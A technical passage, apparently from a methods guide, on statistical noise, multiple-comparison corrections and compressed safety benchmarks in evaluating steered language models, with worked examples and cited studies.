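A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. The model therefore has a pass probability on each item, pᵢ, instead of a fixed result. *Data noise* comes from which items the team happened to draw, since some have higher pass probabilities than others. *Prediction noise* comes from the model answering the same item differently on different runs. By the law of total variance, the two add up to the familiar p(1 − p):

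$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2}_{\text{data variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prediction variance}}$$

Suppose a model passes half of the items 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its average is 60%, and every item's pass rate is 30 points from that average, so the data variance is 0.09. The prediction variance is 0.09 on the easy items and 0.21 on the hard ones, or 0.15 on average. The total variance is 0.24, which equals 0.6 × 0.4.

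The ordinary standard error for a random sample, run once, therefore already includes prediction noise. For the full-benchmark score, the finite-population formula gives a standard error of zero when a team runs all 200 items, but that is correct only if the model always gives the same answers. The model in this example would still have a standard error of 2.7 points from prediction noise alone.

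### Twenty questions ten times, or two hundred once

If a team runs n random items K times each and averages the results, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}/K}{n}$$

Repeating runs reduces only the second part. For the model above, running 20 questions ten times gives a standard error of 7.2 points, while running 200 questions once gives 3.5 points with the same number of answers. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error for the 20 questions would not fall below 6.7 points.

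The same formula applies to a before-and-after difference, but the data variance is now the variation in how much each item's pass probability *changed*. If steering lowers every pass probability by 3 points, that variation is zero. If steering instead makes the model refuse a random 5% of the items, the average loss is again 3 points, but some items lose everything and the rest lose nothing. The table gives standard errors in points for the example model:

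| Design | Score | Difference, even damage | Difference, concentrated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 questions, once | 11.0 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| 20 questions, ten times | 7.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 200 questions, once | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 100 questions, once | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 questions, ten times | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

Repeating the same questions detects damage as well as adding new ones when the damage is spread evenly across questions, but less well when it is concentrated in a few. In the concentrated case, 36% of random 20-question sets contain none of the questions the model refuses, so repeating those sets would never reveal the damage.

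For a fixed number of answers, asking new questions is at least as good as repeating old ones. Repeats are useful when there are no new questions to add, as with the 100 anchor items in tinyMMLU. They make the anchor score less noisy, but they don't remove the error that arises when the anchors poorly represent a steered model's performance on the full benchmark.

To find out whether repeats are worth running, a team needs only to run the unaltered model twice and count the items whose result changed. The share that changed is, on average, twice the prediction variance, and would be 30% in the example. It varies a good deal between set-ups. If 53% of items change at least once in ten runs, as on MMLU-Pro, then two of those runs differ, on average, on at least 10% of items. Kübler and colleagues' other reruns of unchanged models differed on only 1.3% to 2.8%.

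### Which kind of noise is larger in practice

Wang measured prediction noise and data noise on several benchmarks by comparing every pair of models item by item, using millions of individual results. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, each model answered each question about 1,000 times. The standard error of a paired difference from prediction noise was about twice that from data noise. Prediction noise was also usually larger on other benchmarks, because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar ability.

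Prediction noise exceeded data noise by a wider margin when Wang compared two closely related models, both trained from the same starting model, on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison of single runs to be significant. Averaging out most of the prediction noise reduces the required difference to 2 to 4 points.

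These results support repeated runs for steering comparisons, since a model and its lightly steered version are also closely related. But all of Wang's data came from unsteered models, and a steering vector that makes the model fail on one kind of question would increase the data noise.

Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for averaging repeated runs. On CRUXEval, a code-reading benchmark, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but total noise stayed about the same. At a low temperature the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, so an item it would otherwise pass 60% of the time becomes a near-certain pass, and one it would pass 40% of the time becomes a near-certain failure. If the model in a steering paper always outputs the most likely word, every rerun may give identical scores, but the estimate of its general ability is no more precise.

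Separating data noise from prediction noise requires a correction when the number of runs per question, K, is small. An average over five runs still contains some prediction noise, which is counted as data noise in a naive calculation. On MATH500 with five answers per question, the uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Subtracting the estimated prediction variance divided by K corrects for this.

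Averaging over repeated runs also makes very small differences statistically significant, whether or not they matter. Wang gives the example of two models, one that answers each true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Enough repeats will make the one-point gap significant, yet both models would score 100% if each took a majority vote over many of its own answers.

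### Contests with thirty questions

Prediction noise is easiest to see on the small mathematics contests used to test reasoning models. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three benchmarks, including AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. In a later comparison of ten runs per model, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. On MATH500, the standard deviation over three runs was only 0.3 points.

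At a score of 28.7%, the total variance per question is 0.205, so the standard error for 30 questions in a single run is 8.3 points. By the law of total variance, the 4.8-point spread between those AIME runs accounts for about a third of the variance in the score. The rest is data noise from the choice of questions, which rerunning can't measure because every run uses the same 30. After ten runs, the standard error for the model's ability on questions of this kind would still be about 6.9 points.

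Ten runs are much more useful for comparing two models on those 30 questions. DeepScaleR, a further-trained version of the DeepSeek model, averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points. That gain would be about as large as its standard error from run-to-run variation with one run of each model, but is more than three times the standard error with ten. DeepScaleR also gained 8 points on the following year's contest, so the improvement looks real. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain for the OpenRS models, whose developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points.

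They recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small, and later results suggest that fewer would be risky. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on one contest with three evaluation seeds, even though each score was an average over eight attempts per question. When averaged over four contests, the scores from the three seeds were within 1.3 points of each other. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 can give different impressions of a model's performance.

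Some of the variation comes from the computing system. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024, even after averaging over several seeds. By chance alone, five ten-run averages would typically span 4 or 5 points, so hardware and software probably contributed too. A comparison of a model before and after a change should run both versions on the same system.

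### When the training run is the source of noise

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples. *Seed noise* is the variation between training runs that differ only in these choices. Rerunning a finished model doesn't measure this variation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek and compared training recipes. They then trained one recipe three times with different seeds, and the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 items. The models always chose the most likely word, so random word choice did not cause the differences. The 7.7-point range exceeded the largest effect they had measured between recipes, which was 6.3 points.

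If a team trains S models with different seeds and tests them all on the same items, the variance of their average score is approximately

$$\frac{\text{seed variance}}{S} + \frac{\text{data variance}}{n} + \frac{\text{prediction variance}}{SnK}$$

Adding benchmark questions does not reduce seed noise. The standard deviation between the three Greek models was 4.4 points. If two recipes each have that much seed noise and the team trains each one once, the difference between their scores has a standard error of at least 6.2 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that detecting a 6.3-point effect with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per recipe, and a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

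Three runs are too few to estimate seed noise precisely. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 to 28 points. The variation also looks more like an occasional failure than steady noise, since two runs nearly agreed and the third did badly on logic and on following the answer format. The result shows that seed noise can be larger than the effects a team is studying, but the estimates of how many seeds are needed are rough.

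Training many copies of a model is often too expensive, so *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the spread in scores between checkpoints, the snapshots saved during a single training run, could serve as a cheaper indicator of noise. It compared this spread with the spread across ten small models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Benchmarks whose scores varied more from one late checkpoint to the next also tended to vary more across starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data orders (R² = 0.86). On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores from the last 30 checkpoints of one model spanned 1.7 points.

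A team that compares only final checkpoints could therefore report a one-point gain that depends on when training stopped. Averaging the last few checkpoints reduces this noise. When Heineman and colleagues used the ranking of small models to predict the ranking of larger ones, averaging checkpoints at both sizes raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3% on their 30-task average. In Wang's SWE-bench comparison, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the paired difference from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. But every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a smooth training curve is not evidence of low data noise.

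### A steering vector is also an estimate

Steering does not change the model's weights, so there is often no training seed. But researchers compute the steering vector from a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a somewhat different vector.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets, each with 1,000 questions about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question, Braun recorded the model's activations with the answer that showed the behaviour and with the answer that didn't, and took the difference. Each steering vector is the average of these differences over 250 questions. Braun chose that number after experiments on how quickly the vectors stabilised, and tested each vector on 500 other questions.

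How many questions a vector needs depends on how well the individual differences agree. Cosine similarity measures agreement in direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. If the differences have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of c with each other, two vectors computed from separate samples of m questions will have a similarity of about

$$\frac{mc}{1+(m-1)c}$$

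When c, which measures how well the differences agree, is 0.1, two vectors built from 20 questions each have a similarity of only 0.69. Using 250 questions for each vector raises the similarity to 0.97, but if c is 0.01, the same number gives only 0.72. Braun found that steering was also less reliable on datasets where the differences agreed poorly. The behaviours that are hardest to steer may therefore have the noisiest vectors, in which case a single vector would be weak evidence about them.

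Braun computed vectors from seven types of prompt, and the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but performed about equally well overall. The direct way to measure how much scores vary with the sample of prompts is to draw several samples, compute a vector from each, and run the whole evaluation with every vector.

Published error bars can leave this step out. *Topological Steering* (Guérand and Nguyen, 2026) builds a vector from clusters of activations instead of a plain average. Over five seeds, this vector separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the ordinary difference vector by an average of 0.0092, with a standard deviation of 0.0022. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.00097. The 95% multiplier for five runs is 2.78, so the interval runs from 0.0065 to 0.0119.

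This interval covers the random choices inside Guérand and Nguyen's procedure, and it shows that the improvement didn't depend on one lucky seed. They kept the model, settings and data split fixed, so the interval doesn't measure how the result would change with other prompts for building or testing the vector. Their measure uses only activations, so the interval also doesn't cover variation in the steered model's text. They had used the same five seeds to screen candidate settings, which may make the average somewhat too favourable.

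The improvement of 0.0092 is also small, about half a percent of the 1.97 that the ordinary vector scored on this scale in a separate run on the same model. Drawing a new split of the prompts for each seed would have given a more informative interval with little extra work.

### Judges and the wording of prompts

Multiple-choice benchmarks have an answer key. Claims about refusal or harmfulness usually rest on a judge, often another language model that reads each response and classifies it. Guérand and Nguyen gave the same responses to 104 harmful prompts to three automatic judges. The rates below are the shares of responses that each judge counted as successful attacks:

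| Judge | Before steering | After steering | Extra responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 51.0% | 69.2% | 19 |
| HarmBench classifier | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 2.9% | 3.8% | 1 |

All three rates rose, but the size of the increase depends almost entirely on the judge. Comparing rates before and after steering doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison removes a judge's error only if that error is the same both times. Using more prompts wouldn't solve it either.

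In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing measured how much judges and wording contribute to variation in scores. One test used three judge models and five wordings of the instructions on 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance of the final score. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording affected each judge added 12.4%. The wording by itself and repeated runs each contributed less than 0.5%.

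A team with one judge would reduce noise far more by adding a second and third judge than by repeating runs. Messing projects that three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it only slightly further, at 120 times the cost. Averaging judges makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but only a comparison with trusted human labels can show whether the judges are right.

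On MMLU, which uses no judge, the items accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. This range is small but wider than the one-point drop in the opening case, so both versions of the model need to be tested with the same wording.

A fifth wording didn't ask the model to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off for running too long. Messing excluded that wording. Including it and counting the unfinished answers as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. A similar problem could affect a steered model that can still produce the right answers but no longer keeps to the format. Its score would then fall sharply under one wording and hardly at all under another.

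Leaving these sources out makes an interval *less* trustworthy as the data grow. With V wordings and M judges, and ignoring the interactions between them, the variance is roughly

$$\frac{\text{item variance}}{n} + \frac{\text{wording variance}}{V} + \frac{\text{judge variance}}{M}$$

An ordinary 95% interval includes only the first term, the noise from sampling items. Suppose a model's true rate is 60%, and the choice of judge typically shifts the score by 2 points. With 100 items, the interval extends 9.6 points either way, so the judge hardly matters and the interval still contains the true rate about 93% of the time. With 2,000 items, it extends only 2.1 points and contains the true rate about 65% of the time, because adding items narrows the interval without reducing the judge's shift.

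Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The target was the average over three judge models and five wordings. Ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording covered this average reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Intervals that accounted for variation across judges and wordings covered it at least 95% of the time.

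For AI agents, the choice of software that gives the model its tools and instructions can affect scores, much as prompt wording does. Messing examined 16 neighbouring pairs of models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The published intervals, which account only for variation between reruns, separate 4 of these pairs. Once the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and software, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

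## Many comparisons and the choice of the best setting

The tests described so far mostly treat one comparison at a time, but a steering study usually makes many. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried 110 settings (22 layers at 5 strengths) for each of five behaviours in three models, a total of 1,650 steered runs. Vu and Nguyen scored 216 steered versions on six subsets, which allows 1,296 comparisons with an unsteered model. If steering had changed nothing, tests with a 5% false positive rate would still flag about 65 of those 1,296 comparisons on average.

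A more modest study, with two methods, four models and five benchmarks, has 40 comparisons. If no alteration has any effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{40} = 87\%$$

On small samples, the exact McNemar test produces fewer false positives than its nominal 5% rate. With ten discordant items, it flags a change that has no real effect only 2.1% of the time, so 40 independent tests have a 58% chance of at least one false positive.

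Tests that share questions are also not independent. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time, but the six pairwise comparisons did so 19% of the time. Sharing models and questions correlates the tests' errors, so the average number of false positives stays the same but they are concentrated in fewer studies.

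### Three ways to correct a list of p-values

Suppose a team compares a model with its steered version on six benchmarks and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. Without correction, five of the six are significant. The table gives the threshold for each p-value under three common procedures.

| Benchmark | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
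| B | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| C | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| D | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| F | 0.600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Flagged | A to E | A | A, B | A to D |

*Bonferroni* divides 5% by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every p-value. *Holm* divides 5% by the number of tests still left, so the threshold rises from 0.05/6 to 0.05/5 and so on. It stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, which here is C's.

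Benjamini–Hochberg sets each p-value's threshold at 0.05/6 times its rank. It finds the last p-value in the table that meets its threshold, then flags that one and every one above it. C misses its threshold, but the procedure still flags it because D, in the next row, meets its own.

Bonferroni and Holm keep the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of even one false positive in the set, at or below 5%, however the tests are related. Holm flags everything Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so it is the better choice for a list of p-values. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the *false discovery rate*, the average share of flagged results that are false, at or below 5% if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. It suits a team looking for settings to test again, which can tolerate a few false leads, but a paper that names the benchmarks steering damaged should use Holm.

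Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a published ranking. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards, under either Bonferroni or Holm. For one of those three, an alternative statistical model of the same data gave a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

The number of comparisons grows quickly when every condition is compared with every other. In Arawjo's example, eight models and five prompts give 40 combinations, which form 780 pairs. Basic corrections are stricter than necessary when the conditions share items, because they don't account for how closely the tests are related. For small evaluations, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which uses the fact that some pairs can't differ if others are equal, or Romano–Wolf, which resamples the data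 to estimate how the tests vary together. He advises using Romano–Wolf only with at least 30 items.

### What correction costs with 100 items

With 40 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/40, or 0.00125. Ten losses with no gains give p = 0.00195, which is above the threshold, but eleven give p = 0.00098, which is below it. A paired comparison on 100 items therefore needs a net change of at least 11 points, up from 6 without correction. If 20 items change in either direction, at least 18 must change in the same direction, for a net change of at least 16 points.

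Suppose steering breaks 10% of all items and fixes none. The uncorrected test on 100 items detects this 94% of the time, but the corrected test does so only 42% of the time. More items can make up for the lost power, and a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests only about doubles the number needed per test. If 10% of items are discordant, detecting a 2-point loss with 80% power takes about 2,000 items for a single test and about 4,100 with the correction.

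Another option is to plan fewer tests. Wang suggests dividing each benchmark's difference by its standard error, adding up the results, and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. If six benchmarks each show a loss of one standard error, none is significant alone, but the combined value is 2.45 standard errors and p is 0.014.

These corrections don't help show that nothing got worse, because they make losses harder to detect. Showing that still requires a non-inferiority test on every benchmark. If a team claims success only when all 40 benchmarks pass, the tests need no correction, because a false claim would require passing the test on a benchmark where the loss exceeds the margin, which happens at most 5% of the time.

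### The best of 36 settings

Choosing the best setting causes a separate error. Suppose a team tries 36 steering strengths on 100 prompts and reports the highest score. Chance probably raised that setting's score on those prompts, so the reported score is too high on average. A Bonferroni correction may stop the team from calling the result significant, but it doesn't lower the inflated score.

If all 36 settings are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score is on average 2.12 standard errors above the true one. For a true success rate of 60%, that is 10.4 points. In practice, the settings share prompts, so the common shift doesn't affect which one wins. If any two settings give different results on a share d of the prompts, the average inflation is about

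$$2.12 \times \sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

The difference between two scores has a variance of d/n. Half of that belongs to each setting, which gives the d/2n in the formula. For 36 equally good settings and 100 prompts:

| Prompts on which two settings differ | Average inflation (points) |
|---|---|
| 48% (independent) | 10.4 |
| 20% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 4.7 |
| 5% | 3.3 |

If the unsteered model is as good as the settings and differs from each of them on the same share of prompts, the best setting will appear to beat it by these amounts. Neighbouring strengths often behave almost identically, which reduces the inflation further. The inflation is also smaller if one setting is truly much better than the rest, because that setting would win without luck.

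The multiplier grows slowly with the number of settings, so trying fewer helps less than one might expect. It is 1.16 for five settings and about 2.5 for the 110 in the sweep by Hundia and colleagues.

### Choosing on some items and reporting on others

Researchers can avoid an upward bias in the reported score by choosing the setting on one set of items, called validation items, and reporting its score on others. Luck on the validation items doesn't carry over to the new ones. Hundia and colleagues did this with 50 validation and 50 test questions per behaviour. Steering raised Gemma's rate of short-sighted choices from 24% to 98% on the test questions, a change far too large to be luck. But a score of 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of 5.7 points, so their smaller effects remain uncertain.

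They also shortened the search by trying only the three layers where the activations used to build the steering vector best separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. This took 15 runs instead of 110 and recovered a median of 97% of the improvement from the full search.

*Painless Activation Steering* (2025) plots the validation accuracy of the best of 18 layers at each steering strength. Such a plot is useful for choosing a strength, but the accuracies it shows overestimate how well steering will work.

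*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) shows how much choosing the best setting can affect a comparison of methods. The researchers built steering vectors from different parts of a text and reported the best score over a grid of layers and strengths, using 70 to 100 questions per target behaviour. Vectors from the end of a prompt beat vectors averaged over finished answers by 21.7, 31.3 and 30.5 points in three models. When the researchers instead chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others, repeating this over five random splits, the advantages fell to 19.8, 28.7 and 28.1 points.

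The conclusion still clearly holds, with the gaps only about 8% smaller. Both kinds of vector went through the same search, so much of the inflation probably cancelled in the difference between them. It would not cancel in a comparison with an unsteered model, which has no settings to choose from. Averaging over 20 target behaviours would not remove it either, since each target's best score is too high on average.

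A team that reports capability on tinyMMLU can't simply split the 100 anchors in half, because their weights are meant for the full set. It could instead choose the strength on a random sample of the other 13,900 MMLU questions. If it chooses the strength by refusal rate alone, the capability score needs no separate validation items, because this doesn't favour settings that scored well on MMLU by chance.

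### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Selection also happens when researchers pay attention only to significant results. Card and colleagues warn about exaggerated effects, and the reader can check this by drawing a random number from 1 to 100 for each of 100 items. A number from 1 to 6 means that steering broke the item, 7 to 10 means that steering fixed it, and anything higher means no change. The true loss is therefore 2 points, and 10% of items are discordant on average. The reader then applies the exact McNemar test, records the net change if it is significant, and repeats the process with new numbers.

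About 490 of 10,000 repetitions should produce a significant result. The average size of these results is 8.4 points, more than four times the true loss, because only unusually lopsided samples pass the test. About 18 of them are gains, so a team could conclude that steering improved the model. With 2,000 items, the average significant loss would be about 2.2 points.

Medical statisticians have found the same pattern. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) examined a collection of randomised trials with a median power of 13%. At that power, a significant result exaggerates the effect by a factor of about 2.9. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme case from Gelman and Carlin, in which power was 6%, significant effects were 9.7 times too large and 24% had the wrong sign. The steering simulation has similar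 power, at 5%, but its errors are milder because the exact test's false positive rate is only about 2%, so the same power reflects a stronger signal.

Multiple-testing corrections make the exaggeration worse. Under Bonferroni with 40 tests, an estimated loss in the simulation would have to be at least 11 points to be significant, over five times the true loss. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) makes this point about corrections in general. It also shows that when power is below 50%, the confidence intervals of significant results contain the true value less often than they should.

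### Estimating all the effects together

Some statisticians therefore object to correcting p-values at all. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that the usual corrections leave each estimate where it is and widen its interval, which can bury real effects. They recommend a *hierarchical model*, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each one towards the others. In its simplest form, the estimate for one comparison is

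$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\,(\text{observed} - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average effect over all comparisons, and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. If the observed effects vary no more than noise would explain, τ is close to zero and every estimate moves to the average, but if they vary much more, the estimates hardly move.

Suppose a study has 40 comparisons, each with a standard error of about 3.2 points, so SE² is 10. The average loss is 1 point, and the observed losses have a variance of 16, which leaves 6 for τ². One comparison shows a loss of 9 points, from ten lost items and one gained. Its p-value is 0.012, which is above the Bonferroni threshold. The hierarchical estimate is 1 + 6/16 × 8, or 4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. This is some evidence of damage, despite the Bonferroni result, but the estimated loss is less than half the observed one.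 The calculation treats μ and τ as known, and allowing for their uncertainty would widen the interval, possibly enough to include zero.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models to AI evaluations with questions nested within subjects and benchmarks, including evaluations with fewer than 20 results. They state that multiple comparisons need no adjustment because one model estimates all the parameters simultaneously. But the protection comes from pulling the estimates toward each other. Simultaneous estimation alone isn't enough, since a model could estimate 40 unrelated effects at once and leave each as noisy as before.

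*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model in this way to judge whether stopping evaluations early changes their results. The model pools the comparisons from several evaluations, which helps settle cases that were undecided on their own.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. This is encouraging for small evaluations, but hierarchical models pull estimates toward one another, which tends to make them stable whether or not they are right.

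The main risk in steering research is that steering badly damages a single ability. Suppose steering lowers the mathematics score by 15 points and has no effect in the other 39 comparisons. With the same standard errors, the simple model would estimate the mathematics loss at about 6 points, because large losses are rare across the comparisons. If 15 of the 100 mathematics answers change from right to wrong and none change from wrong to right, the loss is easily significant after a Bonferroni correction, and the observed difference in scores gives its correct size.

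A statistical model that groups similar benchmarks, or allows for occasional large effects, would handle this case better. NIST fitted related statistical models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that these methods often gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. Evaluators can check some of those assumptions against the data. Reporting the original scores beside the adjusted ones would also let readers spot a large loss that the adjustment had shrunk.

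## What compressed safety benchmarks can and cannot show

Two studies from 2026 used item response theory (IRT) to shorten safety benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. Both found that a few dozen well-chosen items can reproduce most of a ranking of models, so screening many models takes less work. An alignment team usually asks a narrower question, such as whether its method made one model slightly safer, and a short test gives much weaker evidence about that kind of change.

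### Ranking models with six questions

Spagliardi and colleagues applied adaptive testing, which picks each item based on the model's earlier answers, to six safety benchmarks. In each trial, they held out ten models, fitted the IRT parameters to the rest, and ranked the ten by abilities estimated from a subset of items. They calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the full benchmark's, then averaged it over 70 to 100 trials.

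The table shows how many items adaptive testing needed to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation reached with the same number of random items. For SafetyBench, it shows the number of items at which the team stopped searching.

| Benchmark | Models | Full size | Items run | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
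| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six of 5,694 items cuts the number of prompts by 99.9%, but random selection also does well on AIR-Bench. With 38 items, it reached 0.93, against 0.94 for adaptive testing. Adaptive testing therefore needs at most a few dozen fewer prompts per model than random selection, and most of the 99.9% reduction is possible because a rough ranking needs very little data.

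On HarmBench, random selection did slightly better than adaptive testing, and on SafetyBench it did much better once the subset was large. With 19 SafetyBench items, adaptive testing led 0.71 to 0.46, but with over 3,000 it reached only 0.82. Noise would have shrunk with that many items, so the problem was probably bias. The cause may be that only 19 models were left to calibrate 11,435 items, though WMDP had equally few models and adaptive testing did slightly better there.

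Spagliardi and colleagues also built fixed subsets by repeatedly adding the item that most reduced the calibration models' standard errors. These subsets did nearly as well as adaptive testing, with correlations of 0.88 from six AIR-Bench items and 0.87 from 51 Anthropic Red Team items.

### Three tests of 25 questions

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items. They fitted IRT to each benchmark separately, then used factor analysis to find a few underlying quantities that explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Three factors explained 77% of the variance in the models' abilities. The team named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and built a fixed 25-item test for each.

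The tests were calibrated on three quarters of the models and evaluated on the rest, over 20 random splits. Random subsets of the same size were scored the same way, so any advantage the tests have over them comes from the choice of items.

| Test | Error, selected | Error, random | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
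| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

These errors are almost certainly on the 0-to-1 scale of the benchmark scores, which makes them about 4 to 7 percentage points. That is good for 25 items, but too imprecise to show that a method raised refusals by 3 points. A blog post by the team, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, describes the errors as about 5% of a standard deviation, which can't be right because errors that small would give rank correlations above 0.99.

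The advantage of selection also shrinks quickly as the number of items grows. On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, score estimates from ten adaptively chosen items had 18% to 34% less error than estimates from ten random ones. With 25 items, the advantage was 4% to 21%, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. A team that can run 100 prompts therefore gains little from IRT selection on these benchmarks.

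Part of the reason is that item parameters are themselves noisy estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their set of models into two halves, found the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and measured the same items on the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. The same inflation affects the best of 36 steering settings. Adding a prior that made extreme values less likely raised the share kept to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data for which standard IRT methods were designed.

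### What a high rank correlation leaves open

Both studies use the Spearman correlation. For n models, where D is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum D^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose a subset ranks ten models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. Every model is off by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 10 and the rank correlation is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. That is higher than any adaptive result in the first table, even though the subset gets all five of these close comparisons wrong.

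Models with very different scores are easy to rank, so the rank correlation depends heavily on which models the researchers include. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows this with ten-item subsets of two capability benchmarks. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, was 0.73 on the benchmark where models scored between 25% and 75%, and 0.43 on the one where they scored between 21% and 45%. Yet both subsets could reliably order two models only if the models' scores on the full benchmark differed by at least 6 points.

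"Reliably" here means that the subset ranks the better model first at least 80% of the time. This requires a true difference of at least 0.84 standard errors. The minimum detectable difference for a significance test with 80% power is more than three times as large, at 2.8 standard errors.

Even ordering models correctly is hard when they are similar. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with about 8 billion parameters each on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no selection method could reliably order models less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. With 1,000 items, most methods could order models 2 points apart, but 21% of the pairs were still closer than that. Random selection became competitive at around 250 items.

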